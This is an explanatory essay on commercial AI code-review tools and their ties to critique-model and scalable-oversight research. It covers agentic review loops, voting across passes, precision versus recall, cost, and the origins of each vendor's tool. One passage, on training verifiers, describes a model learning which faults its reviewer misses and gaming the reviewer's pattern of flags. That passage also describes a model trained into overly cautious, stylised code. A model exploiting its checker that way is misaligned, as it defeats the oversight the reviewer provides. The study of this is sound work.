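The order of a text affects what a language model detects in it, so shuffling the diff between passes makes them less likely to share the same mistakes. A finding that turns up in several passes is then more likely to be real. But shuffling adds no information, so if the diff leaves out the clean-up routine, even eight passes will not reveal what the routine does. Voting across passes can also discard a real bug so subtle that only one pass found it.

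Cursor later replaced this fixed sequence with a single agentic loop, in which the model reads the diff, chooses an action such as opening a file, and uses the result to choose the next action. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, a forum summary of Cursor's account, this change brought the largest improvement in the tool's history. Cursor had previously tried to restrain the model, presumably because a model that can't look anything up can't check whether a suspected bug is real. Cursor now tells the model to investigate anything suspicious, since it can read the rest of the code and rule out false alarms.

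Cursor's *AI code review* reports that the average number of bugs Bugbot flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7 over about 40 experiments. The loop was one of many changes during that period, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to it. With an average of 0.7 bugs per run, at least three runs in ten must have flagged nothing.

Anthropic's Code Review also runs several agents in parallel, but each looks for a different class of problem in the diff and the surrounding code. Together they cover logic errors, security vulnerabilities, unusual inputs that the code handles badly, and features that the change would break. A vote can filter findings when eight passes all have the same task, because a bug that only one of them reports is suspect. Anthropic's specialized agents are unlikely to report the same bug, so a vote would throw out most of what they found. Anthropic therefore uses a separate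 step to check each finding.

InfoQ (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nir Zabari complaining that Anthropic had not explained what each agent focuses on or why its tool was better than others. The documentation now confirms that the agents specialise but does not explain how they divide the work.

Cloudflare also uses specialists and has published more detail about them. Up to seven agents cover subjects such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. Cloudflare tells the security agent to flag problems such as credentials written into the code and missing checks on untrusted input. It also gives the agent a list of things to ignore, including theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions and suggestions to use a different library. Cloudflare found this list more useful than the list of things to flag, because without it the agents produced so many speculative warnings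 that developers would have learned to ignore them.

Copilot's redesign was closer to Bugbot's loop. In a preview announced in October 2025, GitHub (2025) gave the reviewer tools for exploring a project. GitHub also planned to combine the model's findings with those of CodeQL and ESLint, older programs that use fixed rules to search code for known patterns of error. These programs give the same result each time, but they find only what somebody has written a rule for.

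GitHub reports that the agentic design initially raised positive feedback by 8.1%, and attributes this to four changes. The agent now records problems as it reads, whereas its predecessor waited until the end and often lost early findings. It can draw on earlier reviews, and it reads linked issues and pull requests. For long changes, it writes a plan first, which makes it less likely to lose track of context.

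GitHub did not measure these four features separately. If the 8.1% is a relative increase, it would take a tool from, for example, 60 favourable reactions in a hundred to about 65. Developers' reactions also don't show which bugs the tool missed. In another GitHub experiment, switching to a more advanced reasoning model raised positive feedback by 6%, almost as much as the new design did, but made reviews 16% slower.

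### Checking the candidates

A tool can check a suspected bug by reading more code or by running the program. Anthropic's verification step checks each suspected bug against the code's actual behaviour, and teams can set a stricter standard in REVIEW.md. For example, they can require the tool to cite a file and line for any claim about what a function does, so that it doesn't guess from the function's name.

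Codex can run the code and its tests. In the earlier example of a program that waits and retries when a server is busy, an agent could simulate a server that never gives a waiting time and check whether the program stops retrying. If it is still retrying after a thousand attempts, that is strong evidence of a bug. Cursor also planned to let Bugbot run code to confirm its findings.

Running code can be difficult because a program may need a database, a password or another company's service before it will start. A test that fails for lack of a database can look like a bug in the change, and a passing test shows only that the code worked in the situation tested. Cloudflare names concurrency bugs as a particular weakness of its reviewers. These bugs occur when overlapping operations happen in an unlucky order, and a program may run correctly thousands of times before the bug appears.

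A checker can also reject a real bug. Trębacz needed an hour to see that a comment on her own code was right, and a checker with a few minutes could easily make the same mistake. She could correct hers because the comment was there to reconsider, but developers never see the findings that a tool discards before posting.

### Merging and ranking

Several agents may describe the same bug in different words. At Cloudflare, a coordinating agent reads all the findings and keeps one copy of each under the heading that fits best. It also removes speculative complaints and nitpicks, and checks uncertain findings against the source code. Cloudflare reserves its most capable models for this job. Copilot groups repeated instances of the same mistake into one comment.

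If two agents find different problems in the same line and the tool merges them into one finding, the author may fix the first and never learn of the second. The order of merging and verification also affects cost. The first version of Bugbot merged its findings before validating them, so it did not have to check the same bug eight times. Anthropic verifies findings before removing duplicates, and its price depends partly on how many findings need verification.

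Anthropic's tool then gives each finding one of three labels. "Important" marks a bug the author should fix before merging, and "Nit" marks a minor issue. "Pre-existing" marks a bug that was there before the pull request, as in the TrueNAS case, so the tool can report it without blaming the author.

Severity depends on the project, and a tool with the wrong standard can make trivial problems look urgent, as CriticGPT sometimes did. Anthropic sets its default standard for production software and suggests that teams working on prototypes or documentation define "Important" more narrowly. Cloudflare reports that its system labeled about 5% of one month's findings as critical, 40% as warnings and 55% as suggestions. It does not report how often its engineers agreed with those labels.

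### Posting comments and reviewing again

A finding has to appear where the author will see it, usually as a comment beside the relevant line. CodeRabbit notes that it cannot post comments to GitHub on lines outside the diff, and it adjusted its use of one OpenAI model to produce fewer such comments. A tool that dropped them could find a bug like the one in TrueNAS but fail to report it. Anthropic also lists every finding in a separate summary, which remains available if GitHub rejects a comment or the line has moved since the review began.

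The author then makes corrections and pushes a new version, which may start another review. By default, Bugbot rereads the whole pull request. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026), in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, acknowledge that this can produce new complaints about code that Bugbot had already passed, and they introduced an option to review only the latest changes. That option reduces such complaints, but Bugbot then doesn't recheck the earlier code for bugs it missed, and it may overlook problems that the new lines cause in the old ones.

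Cloudflare's system reads its previous comments before it reviews a pull request again. It closes those that the author has dealt with and repeats the others. If the author has replied "won't fix", it treats the matter as settled. If the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the author's reasons and either closes the discussion or argues back. Anthropic's tool does not respond to replies, but an author who thinks a comment is wrong can rate it as unhelpful.

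### Offering a fix

Most of the tools can also fix the problems they find. A developer can ask Codex to make a change in the same discussion where it posted its comment. Copilot can pass a problem to GitHub's coding agent or apply several suggested fixes at once, and Bugbot's Autofix feature starts a separate agent to fix what Bugbot found.

A review tool can identify a bug correctly and still suggest a flawed fix, as CriticGPT did with the file-access program, where its fix was only half right. Applying fixes in a batch is riskier because a single click can repeat one misunderstanding in a dozen places. Each fix is also new code that somebody has to review.

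### Cost and duration

At its launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Code Review took about 20 minutes on average and typically cost $15 to $25 per pull request. Documentation updated since July gives the same figures and still describes the product as a research preview. A $20 review costs an employer as much as 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

Cloudflare's reviews were much cheaper, averaging $1.19, and took a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds. Reviews of the smallest changes averaged 20 cents, and those that needed the full set of agents averaged $1.68. At 2.7 reviews per pull request, each pull request cost a little over $3 to review. A team that ran Anthropic's tool as often would pay roughly $40 to $70 per pull request, if every run cost the usual amount.

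The prices are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's is what customers pay for a finished product, while Cloudflare's covers model use but not the engineers who built and maintain the system. One of Cloudflare's models runs on its own service and adds nothing to the bill. Zabari estimated from Anthropic's price that a review uses about three million tokens. Cloudflare's monthly total works out to about 900,000 tokens per review, but most of those were for text the model provider had already processed and stored, which it charges much less for.

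More computation does not necessarily produce a better review. Trębacz and colleagues took serious bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation a newer reviewer could use to find them again. The newer reviewer found a large share of them even with little computation, and extra computation mainly reduced false alarms. But an AI reviewer had already found every bug in the test, so the result is weak evidence about whether a longer search would uncover harder ones.

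In June 2026 Smale and colleagues reported that Bugbot had become more than three times faster and 22% cheaper while finding 10% more bugs per review, partly because Cursor had moved it to a newer in-house model. Nine in ten runs now finish in under three minutes. Developers may not wait for a slow review to finish. Cloudflare's engineers often cancelled reviews because they thought the system had frozen while a model was still working. The company almost eliminated the problem by displaying a message every 30 seconds to say that the model was thinking.

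## Deciding which findings to post

Developers soon stop reading a review tool's comments if it reports everything it suspects. *How to Make LLMs Shut Up* (Choi, 2024) describes this problem at Greptile, which Choi co-founded. The tool would leave as many as ten comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and developers would start to ignore all of them. When the company sorted its past comments, about 19% were good, 2% were wrong and 79% were nitpicks.

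Uber had similar trouble while building a review tool for its own engineers. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) counts two kinds of comment as false positives: those based on something the model made up, and those that are valid in general but don't matter in the specific case, such as advice on speeding up code that doesn't need to be fast. Engineers who saw too many of either stopped paying attention.

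Developers may not want to hear about every real bug. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 open-source projects for bugs, using each project's code as it stood at the start of 2025. A panel of AI judges considered 85% of the agents' findings valid, and the panel agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings that both could decide. The researchers then checked which bugs the maintainers had fixed over the following 18 months. They estimate that, at the same pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least a decade. The agents searched whole projects, and developers are probably more willing to fix a bug in a change that is still open. Even so, a review tool clearly has to judge whether a finding matters as well as whether it is true.

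### The value of a comment

OpenAI's team wrote this judgement down as an expression. Trębacz and colleagues want Codex to post the findings that maximise

`P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm`

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is real, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. C_saved is the loss the team avoids by learning about the bug now. C_human verification is the effort of checking the comment, whether or not it is right. C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong.

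OpenAI has not published values for these terms, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that catching a certain bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the tool is 60% sure, posting is worth 0.6 × 60 − 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 27 minutes. The value falls to zero when

`P(correct) = (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)`

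which here is 15/70, or about 0.21. On these numbers, a comment is worth posting even if it is wrong three times out of four.

By contrast, a nitpick has negative value even when the tool is certain of it. If fixing a misspelt variable name saves 2 minutes and the tool is 90% sure, the value is 0.9 × 2 − 5 − 0.1 × 10 = −4.2 minutes. With complete certainty, it is still −3 minutes. Raising the required confidence therefore won't filter out nitpicks, so a tool needs a separate way to do that. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth mentioning.

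The break-even point also depends heavily on the stakes. For a security hole that would take 40 hours to clean up after, it drops to about 0.6%, so almost any suspicion is worth five minutes of somebody's time. The break-even point rises when false alarms waste more time. iabervon (2026) points out in *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, that developers do not always recognise a false alarm, and that a convincing one may lead them to "fix" correct code and introduce a bug. If that raises the average time lost to a false alarm from 10 minutes to two hours, the 60-minute bug must be about 69% likely to be real before the tool should post it.

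The tradeoffs change again when the reader is another AI agent. In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Building uReview* (2026), Will Bond of Uber said that an agent will deal with 100 nitpicks on a pull request, which would exasperate a person. But a false alarm can make the agent change its code, ask for another review and then change the code back. A tool that serves both kinds of reader may need a separate threshold for each.

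OpenAI gave up some recall to get higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues describe the loss as modest, without giving a figure, and argue that a noisy tool protects nobody because developers will bypass it. Their expression does not fully capture this argument, because it treats each comment separately. At Greptile, nitpicks led authors to stop reading comments, including the good ones. To account for that, C_false alarm would have to include every later comment that goes unread, which would raise the break-even probability well above 0.21.

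Teams can shift the balance by giving Codex written instructions to report only critical breakages it is certain of, as many findings as possible, or something in between. Force Sampling Beam Search gave CriticGPT's developers a similar control, which they set with a number. Written instructions are less predictable. In an experiment in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether short programs met their requirements. When they also asked it to explain its verdicts, the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Choi tried many prompts at Greptile and found none that reduced the nitpicks without also reducing the critical comments.

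### Voting between passes

To use the expression, a tool needs an estimate of P(correct), and asking the model for one does not work well. Ameya Ketkar, Bond's colleague at Uber, said in the same talk that the model always sounds completely sure of its review, even when it is wrong. In 2024, Choi had a model rate the severity of its own comments from 1 to 10, intending to drop everything below 7, and found the ratings nearly random. Uber has since had more success with a second model that grades the reviewing model's comments.

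Another approach is voting, as in the first version of Bugbot, which dropped any bug that only one of its eight passes had reported. To see what such a rule achieves, suppose that each pass has a one-in-two chance of reporting a given real bug and a one-in-ten chance of making a given mistake. The chance that all eight passes miss the real bug is 1/256, and the chance that exactly one reports it is 8/256. A rule that requires two reports therefore keeps 247/256 of the real bugs, or about 96%. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

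| Passes that must report a finding | Real bugs kept | Spurious findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.6% | 57% |
| At least 2 | 96% | 19% |
| At least 3 | 86% | 4% |
| At least 4 | 64% | 0.5% |

Requiring two passes to report a finding, instead of one, loses about 3% of the real bugs and removes two-thirds of the spurious findings. Whether to require three depends on how many places there are where the model might see a bug that isn't there. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 10 real bugs and 30 such places. On average, 1.1 of the real bugs and 4.5 of the spurious ones will be reported by exactly two passes, so a finding reported by two passes has about a 20% chance of being real. That is just below the break-even point of 21% from the earlier example, so the tool would do slightly better to require three. With only 10 such places, the chance would be 42%, and the finding would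 be well worth posting.

This all assumes that the passes make their mistakes independently. If they always agreed, eight passes would give the same result as one, whatever the threshold. They would post half of the real bugs and a tenth of the spurious findings. Partial agreement gives a result between those of full agreement and independence. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) uses a standard formula in which *N* attempts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight passes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

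Nitarach also reports a negative correlation on competition mathematics, but the paper's estimator would have been negative on any data. It equals −1/(*N* − 1) for every problem on which some attempts succeed and others fail, so the result is not evidence in favor of voting.

Althoubi (2026) provides better evidence, from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi ran the same models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The reasoning models also made fewer errors, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. For code review, this probably means that a stronger model will produce fewer false alarms, but a vote will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

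A test by Snyk, a company that sells a rule-based security scanner, shows both kinds of error in code. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small programs five times each. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's scanner had also reported, 134 appeared in all five of a configuration's runs. Of the 161 that the scanner had not reported, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one. Requiring a finding to appear in at least two runs would have removed about half of the findings that the scanner had not reported and few of those that it had.

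The 22 that always appeared are harder to deal with. One of the test programs contains a function that looks as if it sends a command to a database but only prints the text. All 25 scans of that program reported a risk of SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides a database command in ordinary input. The report was false, since there was no database to attack. In another program, all 25 scans reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and this one was probably real. Because the scans were unanimous in both cases, a vote among them would keep the false report along with the one that was probably real.

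Agreement can mislead on a larger scale too. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used groups of AI agents to look for security flaws in well-known software. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the program reacted to altered ones. They all assumed that a correctly formatted decrypted message meant the program had recovered the real key. An agent with no knowledge of the earlier discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran a test, which showed that an attacker couldn't tell the altered messages apart. In another project, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw that was later listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. A test adds information about what the program does, which another vote may not do if the reviewers share an assumption.

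Repeated passes can also raise recall if the tool merges their findings instead of taking a vote. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model combine ten separate reviews of the same pull request into one report. Recall rose from 14% to 30%, while precision, calculated from their other figures, stayed at about 17%. A vote discards any finding that only one pass made. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical security scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 55 appeared in only one scan. The scans all considered the same candidates, and nearly all the variation came from the model classifying the same code as faulty in one run and harmless in another.

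### Learning from developers' reactions

The filter that finally worked at Greptile used developers' reactions to earlier comments. The tool converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar comments had similar numbers. It then compared each new comment with earlier ones to the same team. It blocked a comment that closely resembled at least three the team had voted down, unless the comment also resembled three the team had liked. Within two weeks, the action rate among existing users rose from 19% to over 55%.

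Atlassian, which makes the Bitbucket code-hosting service, trained a small language model on 53,000 review comments to predict whether a comment would lead the author to change the line it addressed. The review tool posts only comments that score above a threshold, which the company chose by trying different values on live pull requests. When Atlassian extended the tool from a few of its projects to all of them, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%, apparently because teams differ in what they consider worth fixing. The rate recovered only after the company retrained the model on comments from the wider group.

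Bugbot turns reactions into written rules. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it draws on downvotes, on replies that explain what was wrong with a comment, and on bugs that human reviewers reported after Bugbot had missed them. It drafts a candidate rule, tests it against new pull requests, and activates it if supporting evidence accumulates. It can later disable a rule that gets bad reactions. By April 2026, users had switched the feature on in more than 110,000 repositories and Bugbot had produced more than 44,000 rules, so most of those repositories presumably had no learned rules yet.

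This kind of learning relies on what developers do, which is only a rough guide to whether a comment was correct. Zhao counts every finding that a developer left unresolved as a false positive, although developers also ignore real bugs. The filters at Greptile and Atlassian used only the text of the comment, not the code. Such a filter will learn a team's habits, including bad ones. It can learn that the team usually ignores warnings about missing checks, but it cannot recognise the one missing check that will crash the program.

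Some designs guard against this. Greptile now exempts critical issues from its learned suppression, though this helps only if the tool recognises them as critical. Bugbot uses human reviewers' comments, which can make it report more, whereas downvotes mostly make it report less. Uber sets separate confidence thresholds for each programming language, type of comment and specialised reviewer, so its tool can filter style comments strictly without also suppressing security warnings. However, only about 10% of the tool's comments receive any feedback.

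### When the tool posts nothing

Copilot posts no comments in 29% of its reviews. GitHub says this is deliberate because "silence is better than noise", and reports an average of about 5.1 comments per review. If that average includes the reviews without comments, the rest have about seven each, not far below the ten that drove away Greptile's early users.

When a review contains no comments, the change may be sound, or the tool may have missed a bug or detected a possible bug but not posted it. The author cannot tell which. GitHub does not break down the 29%, and OpenAI has not published how many real bugs go unreported because it favors precision. In the voting example, raising the threshold from two reports to three would leave about 11 more of every hundred real bugs unposted, and the pull requests containing them would look cleaner.

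The main argument against quiet tools is that an author or reviewer may take the absence of comments as a sign that the code is safe. A withheld finding does little harm if a person then reads the code as carefully as before, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. Even a vendor can describe silence as approval. Cursor (2026) calls code that Bugbot had read but not commented on "reviewed and approved".

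The expression has no term for this effect. It assumes that withholding a comment loses only the saving that comment would have brought. But if the tool's silence makes the human reviewer less careful, the reviewer may also miss bugs that the tool didn't detect. The size of that risk depends on how people behave when a tool has already checked the code, which researchers have studied directly. If the risk is substantial, the best threshold is lower than the one that keeps developers happiest, at least for code where a missed bug would do serious damage. Teams can already act on this. Codex accepts different guidelines for different parts of a project, and Greptile lets a team set the tool's strictness separately for each folder, so payment code can get more comments than an internal prototype.

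## What the tools inherited from critique-model research

CriticGPT and the commercial tools both attach written comments to particular lines of code, and both balance catching bugs against raising false alarms. These similarities are weak evidence that the tools descend from CriticGPT, because its developers had borrowed from code review. Contractors described each planted bug as though they had just caught it in review. Any two systems that imitate a human reviewer will end up with much the same format.

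Better evidence of descent would be a researcher who worked on both a critique model and a review tool, a training method that carried over, or an acknowledgement from the vendor. OpenAI's reviewer shares an author with critique-model research, and OpenAI has acknowledged the connection. Most other vendors trace their tools to practical problems their founders or engineers had with code.

### OpenAI's acknowledged debt

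Maja Trębacz is the only author shared by the CriticGPT paper, by McAleese and colleagues, and the account of the Codex reviewer that she and her colleagues published in December 2025. Each paper had six authors. According to the CriticGPT paper's contributions section, she proposed and built Force Sampling Beam Search, studied the trade-off between thoroughness and false alarms, and ran the experiments in which contractors worked with the critic. This was the part of the project most relevant to a product, because a product's comments have to be worth a developer's time.

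Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT and similar research "shaped our methods" but addressed simpler tasks. To make a reviewer fit for deployment, they added reasoning, tools, and access to the whole repository, and set targets for precision and speed.

OpenAI's 2025 account of its code-review tool doesn't specify which methods carried over from CriticGPT. It mentions none of CriticGPT's most distinctive techniques, which were planted bugs, ranked critiques and the search procedure. OpenAI may still use some of them without having said so. It has documented only that a researcher moved from one project to the other and that it is still interested in how many false alarms a reader will tolerate.

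### Checking code in training and in use

The same account explains why OpenAI does not give developers the system that checks code during training. A training verifier scores a model's attempts at programming tasks, and the scores steer what the model learns. It should catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that it will be over-sensitive. For a deployed reviewer, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every mistake, because developers will ignore a tool that is often wrong.

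An error rate that is tolerable in training can ruin a code-review tool, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a verifier flags 90% of faulty programs and 30% of sound ones, and training rewards the model whenever the verifier raises no objection. Faulty programs earn a reward 10% of the time and sound ones 70% of the time, so training still strongly favours sound code. If the same verifier reviews 100 pull requests, ten of which contain a bug, it flags nine of the faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so three out of four warnings are false.

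A reviewer tuned for human developers might flag half of the faulty pull requests and 2% of the sound ones. In about 100 pull requests, ten of them faulty, it would raise about seven warnings, five of them correct, which developers could tolerate. If the same reviewer were used to train a model, however, it would reward the half of faulty programs that it failed to flag, and the model could learn which kinds of fault the reviewer tends to miss.

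The verifier and the reviewer also have different information. Whoever sets a training task can give the verifier the task's exact requirements, such as a limit of five attempts for a program that retries when a server is busy. A reviewer looking at a real pull request may have only a one-line description, and then has to guess whether a missing limit was a mistake or a choice. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to avoid claiming to know what the developer intended.

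False alarms can also harm training if they follow a pattern. If a verifier flags every function that lacks error handling, the model can earn more reward by adding error handling even where the code doesn't need it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its verifier may produce overly cautious or stylised work that frustrates users and makes later review worse. They therefore train Codex to review code for human readers as a separate task, and monitor how well the resulting reviewer grades Codex's own code.

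CriticGPT worked on training data, but a contractor read its critiques, so a false alarm could waste a person's time as well as produce a wrong label. The 2025 account describes no equivalent of that contractor. Automated checks grade the code in training, and developers read the comments in use.

### Automated review before critique models

Software was commenting on code long before language models could. Static analysis tools, such as CodeQL and ESLint, use rules to examine a program without running it. Stephen Johnson wrote an early one, lint, at Bell Labs in the 1970s to find suspicious constructions in C programs, and programmers still call such tools linters.

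Researchers later replaced some of the rules with machine learning. McAleese and colleagues cite two earlier examples of such work on code review. Gupta and Sundaresan (2018), in *Intelligent code reviews using deep learning*, trained a neural network on past reviews at Microsoft to match new code with comments people had made on similar code. AUGER (2022) used a pre-trained language model to write the comments. Amazon had already announced CodeGuru Reviewer, a commercial service that used machine learning to comment on pull requests, in December 2019. AI code-review products therefore predate both CriticGPT and the 2022 experiments with critiques of summaries.

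McAleese and colleagues considered their system "very different" from the earlier reviewers because it used a much more powerful model and mostly reviewed code that a language model had written. The second difference has since become smaller, because commercial tools review code from both people and agents. Trębacz said in her talk that training should not depend on who wrote the code, since agents will write more and more of it.

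The vendors' worry about false alarms is also more likely to come from static analysis than from critique research. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, said on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud that when companies switch on a rule-based scanner, they get so many alerts that they start turning rules off to keep working at speed. He thought language models had an advantage because teams could tune them and their feedback was more like a colleague's. Trębacz wanted OpenAI's reviewer to complement static analysis without repeating its findings.

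### How other vendors explain their origins

CodeRabbit began as a weekend project while Gill was running an earlier start-up, FluxNinja, with about 15 remote employees. They had started writing code with GitHub Copilot, but code review still slowed them down, so he used language models to look for simple problems that linters could not detect. The project became a separate company, which then absorbed FluxNinja.

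CriticGPT cannot have inspired CodeRabbit's open-source review tool, *ai-pr-reviewer* (2023), which was created on 9 March 2023, more than 15 months before the CriticGPT paper. The tool's documentation, CodeRabbit's *AI-based PR reviewer and summarizer*, lists two general-purpose OpenAI models, `gpt-3.5-turbo` and `gpt-4`, and no specially trained critic. OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries came earlier, but much of CodeRabbit's early engineering dealt with a different problem, the limited amount of text each model could take in. CodeRabbit describes dividing large changes among several models and stages to work within that limit.

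Greptile moved into code review from code search. Its chief executive, Daksh Gupta, says in Initialized Capital's *Founder Spotlight* (2024) that the founders had inherited a friend's hastily written code and wanted an AI system to explain it. They named the company after grep, a command for searching text. In *Announcing our $4.1M seed round* (2024), Gupta presents the product as an expert that answers questions about a company's code, and lists pull-request review as one of four example uses. The announcement appeared less than three weeks before the CriticGPT paper. Greptile now compares its reviewer to an auditor. It argues in *There is an AI Code Review Bubble* that the agent checking the code should not be the one that wrote it, just as an auditor does not prepare the books.

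Cursor built Bugbot to review its own pull requests before selling it, according to Kaplan, Danilek and Varma in *Bugbot 结束公测* ("Bugbot leaves beta"). Models were too weak at first, and *Building a better Bugbot* describes a long period of adjusting models, instructions and processing steps until Cursor's engineers trusted the comments.

The origins of the GitHub and Anthropic tools are less clear. GitHub's plan to combine Copilot's findings with those of CodeQL and ESLint shows the influence of static analysis, but only on a later version of the tool. Anthropic presented Code Review as a response to the growth in its engineers' output. McAleese and colleagues cite work by Anthropic's oversight researchers on debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. Some of that research may have influenced Code Review, but a shared employer does not prove that it did.

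OpenAI is the only one of these vendors known to have credited critique-model research. The others may have drawn on it too, since product announcements seldom list the papers that engineers have read. But the simpler explanation for CodeRabbit, Greptile and Cursor is that they ran into the same problem independently. Once general-purpose models could read code, asking them to review it required no special insight. Cloudflare called this the "next most obvious path", and anyone who got the same noisy results would have had to filter them.

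Greptile also got a result much like OpenAI's with CriticGPT. It reports that on its own set of 209 hard bugs, an Anthropic model found 32, while none of Greptile's engineers found more than five to seven. A company could learn from its own test that models sometimes beat people at finding bugs, without reading OpenAI's paper.

### Similar ways of training a bug finder

A training procedure shared by code-review tools and critique models would be harder to explain by coincidence. The closest match is an idea from Cursor co-founder Arvid Lunnemark in an October 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*. He suggested training one model to insert bugs into working code and another to find them, because inserting a bug is easier than detecting one. Four months earlier, McAleese and colleagues had inserted bugs by hand and named having a model insert them as the natural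 next step.

Lunnemark called this "one very popular idea", so Cursor could have picked it up from OpenAI or from somewhere else. The founders could also have worked it out from the problem themselves. Aman Sanger, another founder, said that even the best models were very bad at finding bugs when simply asked to. He attributed this to the internet having enormous amounts of code but few examples of people detecting real bugs and proposing fixes. If he is right, that shortage is a reason to manufacture examples. It is unclear whether Cursor ever did so for Bugbot, whose published history is mostly about repeated passes, voting and better instructions.

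Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, worked with another company, Applied Compute, to train a bug-finding model on real bugs instead of planted ones. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies traced bugs that developers had fixed back to the commits that introduced them. The model examined the project as it stood at each of those commits and earned a reward for reporting the bugs that developers would later fix.

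SWE-Check's training shares with CriticGPT's the principle that a critique is easier to judge when the bug is already known. But CriticGPT learned from a reward model based on contractors' rankings, while SWE-Check's reward came from comparing its reports with the known bugs. McAleese and colleagues avoided existing collections of bugs because they wanted bugs in the kind of code that ChatGPT wrote. Feng and colleagues wanted bugs like those their customers would meet, in many programming languages.

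They also ran into the usual problem with false alarms. Early versions, trained on a score that gave precision and recall equal importance, flagged many harmless changes. The team switched to a score that favoured precision, then approximated it with a simple reward for each attempt:

`reward = ½ × precision + recall`

The formula seems to favour recall because, when precision and recall start far apart, improving the lower one raises the combined score more. Giving precision half the weight of recall is consistent with a model whose recall began at roughly a third of its precision. From the same starting point, the original score would have given precision only about an eighth of the weight of recall, so the change made false alarms count four times as much.

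OpenAI had to pay contractors for CriticGPT's rankings, whereas Cursor gets the feedback behind Bugbot's learned rules from people's ordinary work.

Critique research may also reach the tools through the models they run on. A company that builds on GPT-5-Codex, for example, benefits from that model's training in code review. Greptile uses Anthropic's software for building agents, as Anthropic's *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK* describes, and will likewise benefit from whatever Anthropic has taught its models about finding bugs. The companies that make the tools also influence the models. Gill said CodeRabbit is almost always testing some frontier model for the AI companies, using its own collection of review problems.

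### From labelling data to shipping code

CriticGPT helped paid raters label data for training ChatGPT. The raters had no stake in the programs they read, most of which nobody would ever run. Customers pay for commercial tools because they help developers correct and ship code.

McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for working on code. OpenAI hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research, which would involve a lot of programming. It is also easier to settle whether a bug is real than whether a conversational answer is good. The third reason, that less buggy code would be useful right away, is the only one that is also a reason to sell a review tool.

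The paper also distinguishes scalable oversight, where criticism helps a person judge an answer, from self-correction, where a system uses criticism to improve its own answer. A comment on a pull request can serve either purpose, depending on whether a person uses it to judge the code or the system that wrote the code uses it to make revisions.

The Codex reviewer is the best evidence that the tools put oversight research to wide use. Trębacz introduced it in her talk as "scalable oversight in practice". She said code review was a natural place to monitor the output of AI systems because developers already did it and trusted it, so OpenAI would not need to persuade them to adopt a new safety procedure. The company tried the reviewer within her team, extended it to every pull request in its internal repositories, and then released it. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external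 pull requests a day.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that "safety requires adoption", so making the reviewer pleasant to use is part of the safety work. Wide use also gives researchers information that a fixed test cannot, such as which comments lead to changes and which bugs still get through. Trębacz hoped to use this information for recursive reward modelling, a proposal in which AI assistants help people evaluate and train stronger systems, which then become the next assistants. The CriticGPT paper had called critiques only the first step of that process and noted that there were few long-term studies of oversight in real use.

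The evidence for seeing the tools as a productivity feature comes largely from how vendors sell them. CodeRabbit promises "Ship more software, faster, with code you trust" on its homepage, *Governance & Control for Agentic Development*. Cursor says that a better Bugbot lets customers "merge code faster", and in its launch announcement, it quoted a manager at the software company Rippling who credited Bugbot with cutting time spent on code review by 40%. Feng and colleagues also trained SWE-Check for speed. In a second phase of training, they penalized slow answers, basing the penalty on how soon people trying an early version had stopped waiting and switched to something else.

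A tool marketed for speed can still help people judge code. Greptile's automatic repair loop is stronger evidence of a move away from that purpose. Greptile's *The independent code validator* advertises "greplooping", in which a coding agent keeps revising a pull request until Greptile gives it five out of five. This may well improve the code, but no person has to read the criticism along the way. The process is much closer to self-correction than to oversight in McAleese and colleagues' distinction, although the critic and the coding agent are separate systems. OpenAI's Codex can work in a similar way when a developer asks it to fix the problems it has found.

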